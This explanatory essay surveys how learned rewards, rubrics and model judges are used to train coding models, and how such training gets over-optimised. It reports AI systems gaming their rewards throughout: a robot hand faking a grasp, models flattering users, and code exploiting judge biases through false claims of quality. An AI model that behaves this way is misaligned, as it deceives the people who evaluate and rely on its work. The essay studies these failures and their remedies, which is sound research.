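OpenAI's announcement of the same research described a different failure. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model had correctly predicted the evaluators' mistaken judgements. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A reviewer who reads a function for half a minute has a similarly limited view of it.

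In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set out a research agenda based on reward modelling. They assumed that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. For outcomes too complex for a person to judge alone, they proposed using reward modelling to train assistants that help with the judging, and then using those assistants to train more capable ones. A person reviewing a large program could then have one assistant look for security holes and another explain the design. They treated reward hacking as an open problem.

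Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train it to continue a text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, neither of which is easy to define. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers disliked inaccurate summaries, and copying is a safe way to be accurate. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

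In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI returned to summaries, this time of Reddit posts. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, which is a poor guide to its quality. The researchers supervised their labellers more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated the references. When the researchers optimised much harder for the reward model's scores, the scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less. Some of these summaries were rude and barely grammatical.

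OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) extended the method to instructions of every kind, with the aim of doing what the user meant. Labellers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the training also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which the reward did not cover. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text into the training.

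### How far a learned reward can be pursued

Measuring the whole rise and fall that Stiennon's team saw would require an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the *gold* model and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

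The gold score first rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The researchers fitted these two curves:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly it becomes misleading. The curve for best-of-*n* is a parabola with slope α − 2β*d*, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest score, but it is the distance at which that score occurs.) Setting the slope to zero for reinforcement learning puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

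The table shows the best-of-*n* curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| *n* | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The score peaks at *n* ≈ 1,400. Beyond that it falls slowly, because each further step in *d* needs many times more samples. Using too many samples in best-of-*n* therefore wastes computing time but does limited damage to the score. Reinforcement learning can take a model much further, because each step starts from the model produced by the previous step, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

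Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from results up to *n* = 1,000, and the curve then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

Gold scores peaked higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. When the researchers optimised a larger language model against the same proxy, it started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

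The study's main weakness is that its gold standard was itself a model. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and gave 0.55 to a muddled sentence that defined a pothole as a structural vulnerability. The curves therefore show how a small model's scores depart from a large model's, but leave out the large model's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curves also leave out cases like the robot hand, in which the labels don't match what people want.

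### What later work adds

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain over the original model is roughly proportional to

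√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *M*, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. Developers should let *K* grow in line with ln *M*, since a smaller *K* wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

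Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln *M* fitted the peak gains far better than *M* or √*M*, though for the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted about equally well. The gold standard was again a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model. Their theory also assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, whereas a useful reward model generalises from the answers it was trained on.

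### Length and flattery

Reward models learn whatever predicts people's choices, including features that people would not endorse. Length is the best-known example. Singhal and colleagues, whose work Kadam cites, found that gains in reward during training came largely from longer answers, and traced this to the reward models. Stiennon's team had earlier found a milder effect. People preferred its larger model's summaries to the reference summaries about 70% of the time, but only about 65% after the team controlled for length.

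Kadam adds that GRPO has its own bias, which lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones. Both effects could make code more verbose, for example by adding comments that repeat what each line does or checks for conditions that can't occur. However, the studies that found these effects did not measure code quality.

Flattery is harder to detect because the rater is the person being flattered. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct answer.

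In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automatic evaluations and in trials with users, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Programmers' ratings could similarly teach a coding assistant to praise a poor design instead of questioning it.

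### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

The most common remedy is a KL penalty, which rewards the model for

(average reward) − λ × (KL divergence from the original model).

The developer chooses λ. The best possible model under this rule gives each output its earlier probability multiplied by e^(*r*/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ therefore means more optimisation pressure.

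Suppose the original model writes the tangled parcel function 69% of the time, the clear one 30% and a lookup table 1%. Their true scores are 2, 3 and 1, respectively. The reward model gives the tangled version 1 and the clear version 2, but its data contained no lookup tables, and it wrongly gives the lookup table 3.

| Penalty λ | Tangled | Clear | Lookup table | Average reward | Average true score |
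|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 69% | 30% | 1% | 1.32 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 44% | 52% | 5% | 1.61 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 1.96 | 2.48 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 2.83 | 1.34 |

A moderate penalty lets training replace tangled functions with clear ones while lookup tables remain fairly rare. With a weak penalty, lookup tables dominate. The reward rises with every row of the table, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

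Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues obtained better true rewards with penalties, which is compatible with Gao's result because stopping near the peak is much better than training past it. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty offers no guarantee if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

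Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained separately. Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of three models. A more cautious rule takes the lowest score. If three models give a program 4.1, 3.9 and 0.5, the average is 2.8 but the cautious score is 0.5, so a program needs a high score from every model to do well. Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles greatly reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models often make the same mistakes. For example, if none of the three models had a lookup table in its training data, all of them might score one too highly.

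Fresh labels address that problem. The developer trains for a while, asks people to compare the new outputs, updates the reward model and continues. In the example above, reviewers would see lookup tables as soon as they became common and reject them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score rises by β*d* ln *k*, so going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

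More labels don't help when the labellers are wrong. People who thought the robot hand was grasping the object would have kept saying so. Maintainers would likewise keep approving a design whose faults appear only later.

### Reward models for code

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, describes how to apply the method to code. Programmers choose the program they prefer from each pair, a reward model learns their preferences for readability and idiomatic style, and a coding model is then trained on the reward model's scores. The large datasets built for this purpose mostly replace programmers' comparisons with cheaper substitutes.

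In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead of people to judge code. They collected four answers to each of 10,000 programming instructions from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities: following instructions, explanation, efficiency, readability or style. A model trained on such ratings learns the rating model's standard of good code, including its biases.

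One bias is that the instructions for rating readability concentrate on comments and documentation. The lowest rating is for code that is hard to follow and has few or no helpful comments, while the highest requires comprehensive comments. In one published example, GPT-3.5 called a program's code clear but gave it 2 out of 5 because its comments were minimal. The clear parcel function would probably score badly too, because it has no comments, even though its names make them unnecessary.

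Weyssow and colleagues used the ratings to train CodeLlama-7B, a small open model. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the trained model beat much larger models on all five qualities. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were smaller, but it still beat versions of CodeLlama with 13 and 34 billion parameters. It also solved more HumanEval+ tasks than before the training. But the researchers did not check the result against human ratings of readability, and GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels.

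In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) took preference data mainly from the history of real projects. When a programmer tidies a file and the project accepts the change, the new version is presumably better than the old one in that respect. They kept changes that several language models judged to have a single purpose, and sorted them under five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. Together with other sources, these changes gave them more than 350,000 pairs of programs for training.

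They also built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and tested more than 50 reward models on it. A model gets a pair right when it gives the better program the higher score, so guessing earns about 50%. For each criterion, the table shows the best result among models that the researchers did not train, followed by the results of two of their own. Themis-32B learned from pairs about all five criteria. The other, in the last column, is a smaller model with 8 billion parameters that learned only from pairs about correctness.

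| Criterion | Best existing model | Themis-32B | Trained on correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 89% | 94% | 90% |
| Speed | 67% | 85% | 59% |
| Memory use | 77% | 95% | 70% |
| Readability and maintainability | 75% | 88% | 62% |
| Security | 78% | 95% | 76% |

Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for judging anything beyond correctness. That is fair to many of them, which score between 50% and 65% on readability and maintainability, but too harsh on the best. The last column may matter more, because it shows that a model that recognised correct code almost as well as any other picked the more maintainable program only 62% of the time. Skill at judging correctness evidently carries over poorly to judging maintainability.

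Themis models take an instruction that names the criterion to apply, so a team can get a separate score for each of the five criteria. When the researchers instead told the standard 8-billion-parameter version to consider all the criteria at once, its accuracy on readability and maintainability fell from 86% to 83%. The loss is small, but a team using this single score also could not control how the model weighed the criteria.

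Themis probably leads partly because the researchers collected many of its training pairs and many of the benchmark's pairs in the same way, though from different projects. The other models weren't trained on pairs collected that way. More than nine tenths of the pairs labelled for maintainability are changes that improved a file's style. An accepted change shows that programmers preferred the new version at the time, but not that the next programmer found the file easier to modify.

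High accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show how a reward model will perform under optimisation, so Paul and colleagues also tested their models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that had been altered to deceive a judge. Themis-32B chose correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the language, while a general reward model with 70 billion parameters did so 56% to 63% of the time. The smallest Themis model was close to guessing. Larger Themis models were harder to fool, which is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, but the test covered only correctness and included no badly structured programs altered to look maintainable.

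Paul and colleagues tested Themis by having it judge finished programs, not by training a coding model on its scores. Weyssow and colleagues did train on learned judgements, but used other language models to assess the result. Robeyns and Aitchison had people compare the resulting programs, but their reward came from static analysers. So none of these studies shows where Gao and colleagues' curves would peak for maintainability, or how much better than ordinary code the programs at that peak would be.

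## Rubrics and model judges

A reward model predicts which program people will prefer but doesn't explain why. A *rubric* makes those reasons explicit in a written list of criteria, so a team can read, debate and change its objective. Usually a *model judge*, a language model that grades outputs, checks whether a program meets each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one score.

Here is an invented rubric for the three parcel functions.

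| Criterion | Weight | Lookup table | Tangled | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tariff's numbers have names | 3 | no | no | yes |
| No check is redundant | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Variable names say what they hold | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| A negative weight causes an error | 3 | yes | no | no |
| Score out of 10 | | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The lookup table ties with the clear version. It has no redundant checks because it has no logic, and it earns three points for crashing on a negative weight. A *gate* that gives zero to any function that doesn't charge 7 for a 2 kg parcel breaks the tie and puts the lookup table last. Without the gate, raising the last criterion's weight from 3 to 4 would make the lookup table win 8 to 7.

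### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on scores of this kind. If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when an answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

*r* = Σ*w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ*w*ⱼ.

Rewarding a program for passing its tests is the special case with a single criterion.

The researchers worked on medicine and science, not code. They had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions, with 7.5 criteria on average. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid), and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, so nobody had to choose numerical weights.

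The second version did best overall. Compared with training on marks that the judge gave without a rubric, it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The gain on the multiple-choice questions is smaller but doesn't have this weakness.

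A further experiment on HealthBench shows where the improvement came from.

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and using both added twelve. A good solution therefore seems to give a model most of what it needs to write a useful rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. The same is likely true of code, where a rule about clear names applies to every function but misses most of what a reviewer would say about a particular one.

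### The difficulty of listing and weighting

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubrics to see which parts mattered. Models trained only on the essential criteria scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics, so the longer list helped. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, perhaps because a model that can list the right criteria can't yet weight them accurately. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that good pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate how another model will fail.

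Even the sign of a weight can be wrong. In one published sample rubric, the pitfall describes something a bad answer does and has a weight of −1. In another, the pitfall also has a weight of −1 but is phrased as a rule about what "the answer must not" do. If a judge applied the formula literally, the second rubric would take a point from every answer that avoided the mistake. The training runs that used the formula didn't have this problem because the researchers phrased pitfalls as things a good answer does and gave them positive weights.

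The number of criteria for a quality also acts as a weight on it. If six of seven equally weighted items in a code rubric concern documentation and one concerns structure, a model gains more from writing comments than from fixing its design. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that models trained on rubrics favour the qualities covered by the most criteria. Their remedy is to group the criteria by quality and compare a model's answers on each quality separately.

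Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, try to avoid using the full list of criteria. Each criterion is yes-or-no, and an output must meet every relevant one, so a single failure is enough to fail it. They train a critic model to name the criterion that an output is most likely to fail, and an outside tool checks whether it does. The critic is rewarded if the output fails, and the model that produced the output is rewarded if it passes.

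Suppose a function handles 29 of 30 edge cases. Its average score over all the cases is 0.97, close to a perfect function's score of 1. A check chosen at random would have a 1 in 30 chance of finding the fault, whereas a good critic would identify it directly.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, where the tool checked facts against Wikipedia. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight sentences, the method scored 0.889 for factual precision, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every fact, and training needed 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. A reward model without fact-checking scored 0.723. In code generation, where the critic proposed test cases, the method had the best average score of those compared, using 9% of the training data.

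This is a good answer to the problem of listing criteria, provided that there is a way to check whether the critic is right. Running a test can settle a claim about an edge case, but if the critic claimed that the tangled parcel function was hard to follow, a person or another model would have to judge.

### FrontierCode

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present the fullest attempt to specify what makes code good, a benchmark based on whether a project's maintainers would merge a model's patch. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own software engineering models, so the company has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents.

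More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours in all. Their criteria cover six areas:

- behavioural correctness: the patch solves the problem;
- regression safety: it doesn't break anything that worked before;
- mechanical cleanliness: it passes the project's build, lint and style checks;
- test correctness: the tests that the model wrote capture the intended behaviour;
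- scope: the patch touches only what it needs to;
- code quality: it follows the project's conventions and sound design patterns, and colleagues can read it.

Maintainers mark some criteria as *blockers*. A patch gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets only if it meets every blocker. Blockers can concern scope or speed as well as correctness.

The graders use tests and commands where they can, and a model judge mainly for code quality. They check model-written tests by running them on the original code, where the tests should fail. Some tests, including some in SWE-bench Verified, required particular names, so another tool has a language model adapt tests to the patch's names and wording before running them. This makes good solutions less likely to fail for superficial reasons, but the language model could also change a test so that it misses a real fault.

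### Two patches that print the same warning

In one task, the model must write a function called `LOG_WARNING` for jsonschema, a C++ project. The function adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and prints it to standard error (`std::cerr` in C++), the channel that programs use to report problems. The model must then use this function for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines. Here are two ways to print one, with invented messages.

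```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Links to them will stop working.\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Links to them will stop working.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of their current output can distinguish them. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version.

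If the maintainers later change `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first version will send the whole message there, while the second will send only the first line and print the rest on the screen. The second version works properly only while `LOG_WARNING` and `std::cerr` write to the same place, and that dependency recurs wherever the project prints a long warning.

The relevant criterion is a blocker, so the second version scores zero for the whole task. The task asks for one function to handle every warning, and in the second version most of a long warning bypasses that function. The score may still seem harsh, because the task says that warnings always go to standard error, and a maintainer could fix the patch in minutes.

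Here a maintainer wrote down how to tell a natural extension of a program from a patch, for one function in one project. Naur thought that nobody could write down how programmers do this. The criterion doesn't help with the next task, so maintainers have to put their knowledge into the rubrics one task at a time. At 40 hours per rubric, writing as many as Gunjal and colleagues used would take 1.6 million hours, which is why models usually write the rubrics used for training.

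### Attacking the rubric before using it

Each FrontierCode author has to try to cheat their own rubric by writing an incorrect or incomplete solution that still passes. Cognition's agent Devin looks for further exploits. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to test whether the rubric is too rigid. They then write four solutions of varying quality to check that better ones score higher. Other developers and a Cognition researcher then review the task.

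Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, meaning it accepts wrong solutions far less often. Elsewhere in the announcement, the 81% figure also covers false negatives, which are correct solutions that get rejected. Outsiders would struggle to check either claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them.

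These checks are thorough for a test that each model takes a few times. A model in training would be much more likely to find ways around them, since it might attempt a task thousands of times and learn from every undeserved point.

### What the scores show

Cognition announced the benchmark on 8 June 2026 and version 2.0 on 27 October. The table shows the best score in each case.

| Version | Tasks | Best model | Score |
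|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Diamond | 50 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 Main | 100 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0 Extended | all 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 1.1 (October figures) | revised set | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | new set | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |

The rows don't form a trend. At launch, the same model scored between 13.4% and 51.8% depending on the subset, so the difference between 13.4% in June and 54.6% in October doesn't mean that models became four times as good. The rules also changed, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, for example by consulting a source that contains the solution.

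Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a deliberately stricter benchmark than version 1.1. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories and include security fixes and performance work. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Tasks also have 43% more blockers, which lowers scores even if nothing else changes. If a model has an independent 95% chance of clearing each blocker, it has a 60% chance of clearing all ten in one task but only a 49% chance of clearing all fourteen in another.

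Many of the new criteria concern *thoroughness*, meaning requirements that a careful programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the patch should fix both. Cognition also audited the reference solutions more closely. The reference now differs from the change the project merged in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0, partly because Cognition found subtle faults in the merged changes. In one audit, it found a security hole in a project's own code. A patch can therefore fall short of the rubric and still be as good as the change the project accepted.

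The stricter version separates models more clearly. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the open model Kimi K3 by 10 points on version 1.1 (54.6% to 44.2%) and by 28 points on version 2.0 (45.5% to 17.7%). SWE-2, judging by its name one of Cognition's own models, drops from third to sixth of the eight models listed, so the revision did not favour the company's product.

Kadam attributes only a small loss of points to FrontierCode's quality requirements. This suggests that the leading models lose most of their points because their patches don't work properly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean ugly code.

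### How far model judges agree with people

A score for readability or design is only as reliable as the judge that assigns it. Researchers usually test a judge by correlating its ratings with people's, but the result depends heavily on how they run the comparison.

A model judge's measured agreement with people depends partly on the number of human raters, so the same judge could look poor in one study and good in another. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.8 with the average opinion of a very large group, and any two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.31, as in Buse and Weimer's study of students. The judge's correlation would be about 0.45 with one person's ratings, 0.67 with the average of five people's ratings, and 0.79 with the average of 120.

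A judge's correlation with true quality also depends on how much the programs differ in quality. If the judge's errors are as large as those differences, the correlation is 0.71. Among programs that differ only a third as much, it falls to 0.32, even though the judge's errors are the same size. GRPO training is closer to the second case, because it compares several attempts by one model at the same task. A high correlation on a mixture of good and terrible code is therefore weak evidence that the judge can rank those attempts.

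In Kadam's comparison of the analyser loop with best-of-4, the programs were similar. People and the model judge both favoured best-of-4 on average, but the judge's preference was more than twice as large, and the human preference was within the margin of error.

Rubrics can make judges more reliable. Gunjal and colleagues asked judges to choose between a medical answer that practitioners had approved and an altered version. Judges of every size chose correctly more often with a rubric, and the smallest improved most. This task is easier than comparing two honest attempts at the same program, because one answer in each pair had been deliberately changed.

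Judges' scores also depend on features that shouldn't matter. Kadam notes that length distorts them. In 2025, Jiwon Moon and colleagues changed names, comments and formatting in programs without changing what the programs did, then asked models to grade them for correctness. The changes led every judge they tested to score some programs too high or too low, even when it wrote test cases before grading. This sensitivity is harder to detect when judges grade readability, because names and comments are legitimate evidence of it. A false comment such as "handles all edge cases" might still make a function look clearer to a judge.

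### Training on the rubric

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + random error.

The bias term covers, for example, a judge's tendency to give higher marks to answers that are long, flatter the reader, or contain claims of their own quality. If a judge grades a program 16 times and averages the marks, the random error shrinks to a quarter of its size but the bias stays the same. A model can therefore learn to exploit the bias, raising its score while the true quality of its code stays the same or falls.

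*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a model on a rubric for medical consultations raised its coverage of the expected content by five percentage points. The appropriateness of its answers, which the reward did not measure, fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Two judges from different model families then compared answers without seeing any rubric. One preferred the model's answers from before the rubric training in about two thirds of pairs, and the other preferred them in nearly all pairs.

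The judge became less reliable as training went on. It passed answers on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria where a judge from another model family would have failed them before training, and on nearly half after. Some of those disagreements may be the second judge's mistakes, but the rise shows that a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate on answers from a model trained to score well with it.

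Sometimes the trick is simple. *OPD Before RL* found that judges can give high scores to answers that merely claim to be correct.

If a judge gives credit to code for merely claiming to meet a criterion, a coding model could exploit it by adding a comment that its inputs are validated when they aren't. *OPD Before RL* (2026) addresses this problem by making the judge quote the text that supports each criterion and give no credit for the claim alone. The paper's original judge also often gave full marks to every answer to a question, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from because it relies on differences between those answers' scores.

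A rubric can also fail when the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training under weaker and stronger judges. When judges rated overall medical quality from 1 to 7 without a rubric, the model trained under the weaker judge scored 2.26 points lower than before training, and the model trained under the stronger judge scored 0.95 points lower. On the rubric, however, the model trained under the stronger judge scored higher than before training. It had learned to mention the points in the rubric at the expense of precision, relevance and brevity, which the rubric left out.

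Xia and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off within the rubric, where the scores for some qualities fell as the total score rose. A team that tracked only the total would miss this, so it should record each quality's score separately, even if it trains on their sum.

To make rubrics harder to game, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model rarely faces the same rubric twice. Scale Labs, which published the work, says this one-line change reduces gaming with almost no overhead. But each criterion still has about the same weight on average, and dropping criteria can't add a quality that nobody listed. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing faulty rubrics before training starts, much as the FrontierCode team attacks its own rubrics.

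To detect gaming, Yang and colleagues grade the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If one judge always scores half a point too high, its whole curve shifts up, but this can't make the gap between the curves grow. A growing gap is therefore a useful warning of gaming, although the stronger judge can also be wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from medicine, science and general chat. Code has an advantage, because tests can check part of the rubric without a judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining automatically checked rewards with rubric rewards did better than using either alone. But tests can't protect the parts of the rubric they don't cover, so a model could still gain points for readability by writing the kind of comments its judge rewards.

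### Will better judges close the gap?

One reason for optimism is that a stronger judge more than halved the loss of quality in the medical experiment. Strong judges also noticed the decline when they compared answers without a rubric, so they could recognise qualities that the rubric's author had forgotten. A team might therefore drop the rubric and ask the best available judge which program is better.

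That would remove the incomplete list, but training would then optimise against the judge's own preferences. The judges that detected the decline had an advantage because the model had not been trained on their scores. Judges from different model families may also miss the same problems, as the reward models in ensembles did. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models let training go further before quality fell, and the medical results fit this pattern. Better judges will probably allow more optimisation to be done safely, but not an unlimited amount.

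Some of the gap comes from missing knowledge. A judge that has never worked on jsonschema might not flag the second way of printing a warning. Once a maintainer has written the criterion, even a less capable judge can apply it. Stronger models may learn to infer such criteria from a project's code and history, but a plan to send warnings to a file next year might not be recorded in either.

For now, a team that trains on a rubric should also have some human reviewers and a judge from another model family rate the output, without training on their ratings, and stop when those ratings begin to fall. Both can still be wrong about how a design will age. In the warning example, changing `LOG_WARNING` and seeing which version still works is a more direct check.

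## Judging code by how it holds up under later change

You can't tell the clear parcel function from the tangled one by testing what they return, but you can by asking someone to lower the firm's basic charge. The clear version needs a one-character edit, but the obvious edit to the tangled version can make it run forever.

This suggests that a designer need not describe good code in full. Clear names, simple structure and consistent conventions matter largely because they make later work easier, so the designer could leave them out of the objective and measure the effort that later work takes instead. The idea fits Naur's remark that a program's death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change.

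### Maintenance cost as an objective

Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, write this proposal as a formula:

*M*(*C*₀) = E[Σ γ*ⁱ* *M*(*Cᵢ* → *Cᵢ*₊₁)], summed from *i* = 0 to *n* − 1.

Here *C*₀ is the program as first written, *C*₁ is the program after one change, and so on. *M*(*Cᵢ* → *Cᵢ*₊₁) is the hours, money or computing time that a single change takes, and *n* is the number of changes. E is the average over all the futures the program might face. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, makes distant changes count for less. The total for a program would also include the resources spent writing *C*₀.

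Suppose the firm wants a surcharge for fragile parcels. A quick patch adds the surcharge separately in every place that calculates a price, and takes 2 hours to write. The first later change also takes 2 hours, and each one after that takes an hour longer than the last, because there are more places to edit. A clean version puts all the pricing in one function. It takes 6 hours to write, and every later change takes 2. Without discounting future hours, the totals are as follows.

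| Later changes | Quick patch | Clean version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 29 | 18 |

The quick patch is cheaper for up to three changes, and the clean version is cheaper from the fourth onwards.

The firm has to choose without knowing how many changes it will want. If it will want either none or six, the clean version has lower expected total hours only when the chance of six is above 27%. The choice also depends on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.9, the clean version still overtakes the quick patch at the fourth change. With γ = 0.6 it never does, because even an endless series of changes takes 10.75 discounted hours with the quick patch and 11 with the clean version. One reason to discount is that the firm may retire the program. If γ is the chance that each change leads to another, 0.6 means an average of 2.5 changes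 and 0.9 an average of 10.

The kind of change matters as much as the number of changes. Giving names to the numbers in the tariff code helps when prices change, but does little if the firm starts charging by distance. A designer who uses this objective has to specify which changes people will probably ask for and who will make them, instead of what good code looks like.

The formula also misses problems that don't make code harder to change. A slow program, or one with a security hole that nobody has found, may take very little work to change. A team would have to count running costs and damage as well, or check for them separately.

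### Simulating a single change

Nobody can simulate every future, so Wang and colleagues keep only the first term of the series and average the effort of one change over several samples. This shortcut can miss what the full formula was meant to measure. In the surcharge example, the first later change takes 2 hours with either the quick patch or the clean version, so both get the same score.

The benchmark, MaintainBench, takes short Python problems and changes their requirements in four ways: adding a feature that builds on the existing code, changing the interface, changing the data structure, and requiring error handling. GPT-4o drafted the new problems, and experts corrected them. Various systems write the original programs, and one model, GPT-4o-mini, then modifies all of them, so differences in its success should come from the programs it starts with.

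The researchers also built a system, MaintainCoder, in which several agents plan a program's structure and choose standard design patterns before any of them writes code. The table compares it with two plain models at the benchmark's middle difficulty level. A change counts as successful if at least one of five attempts works.

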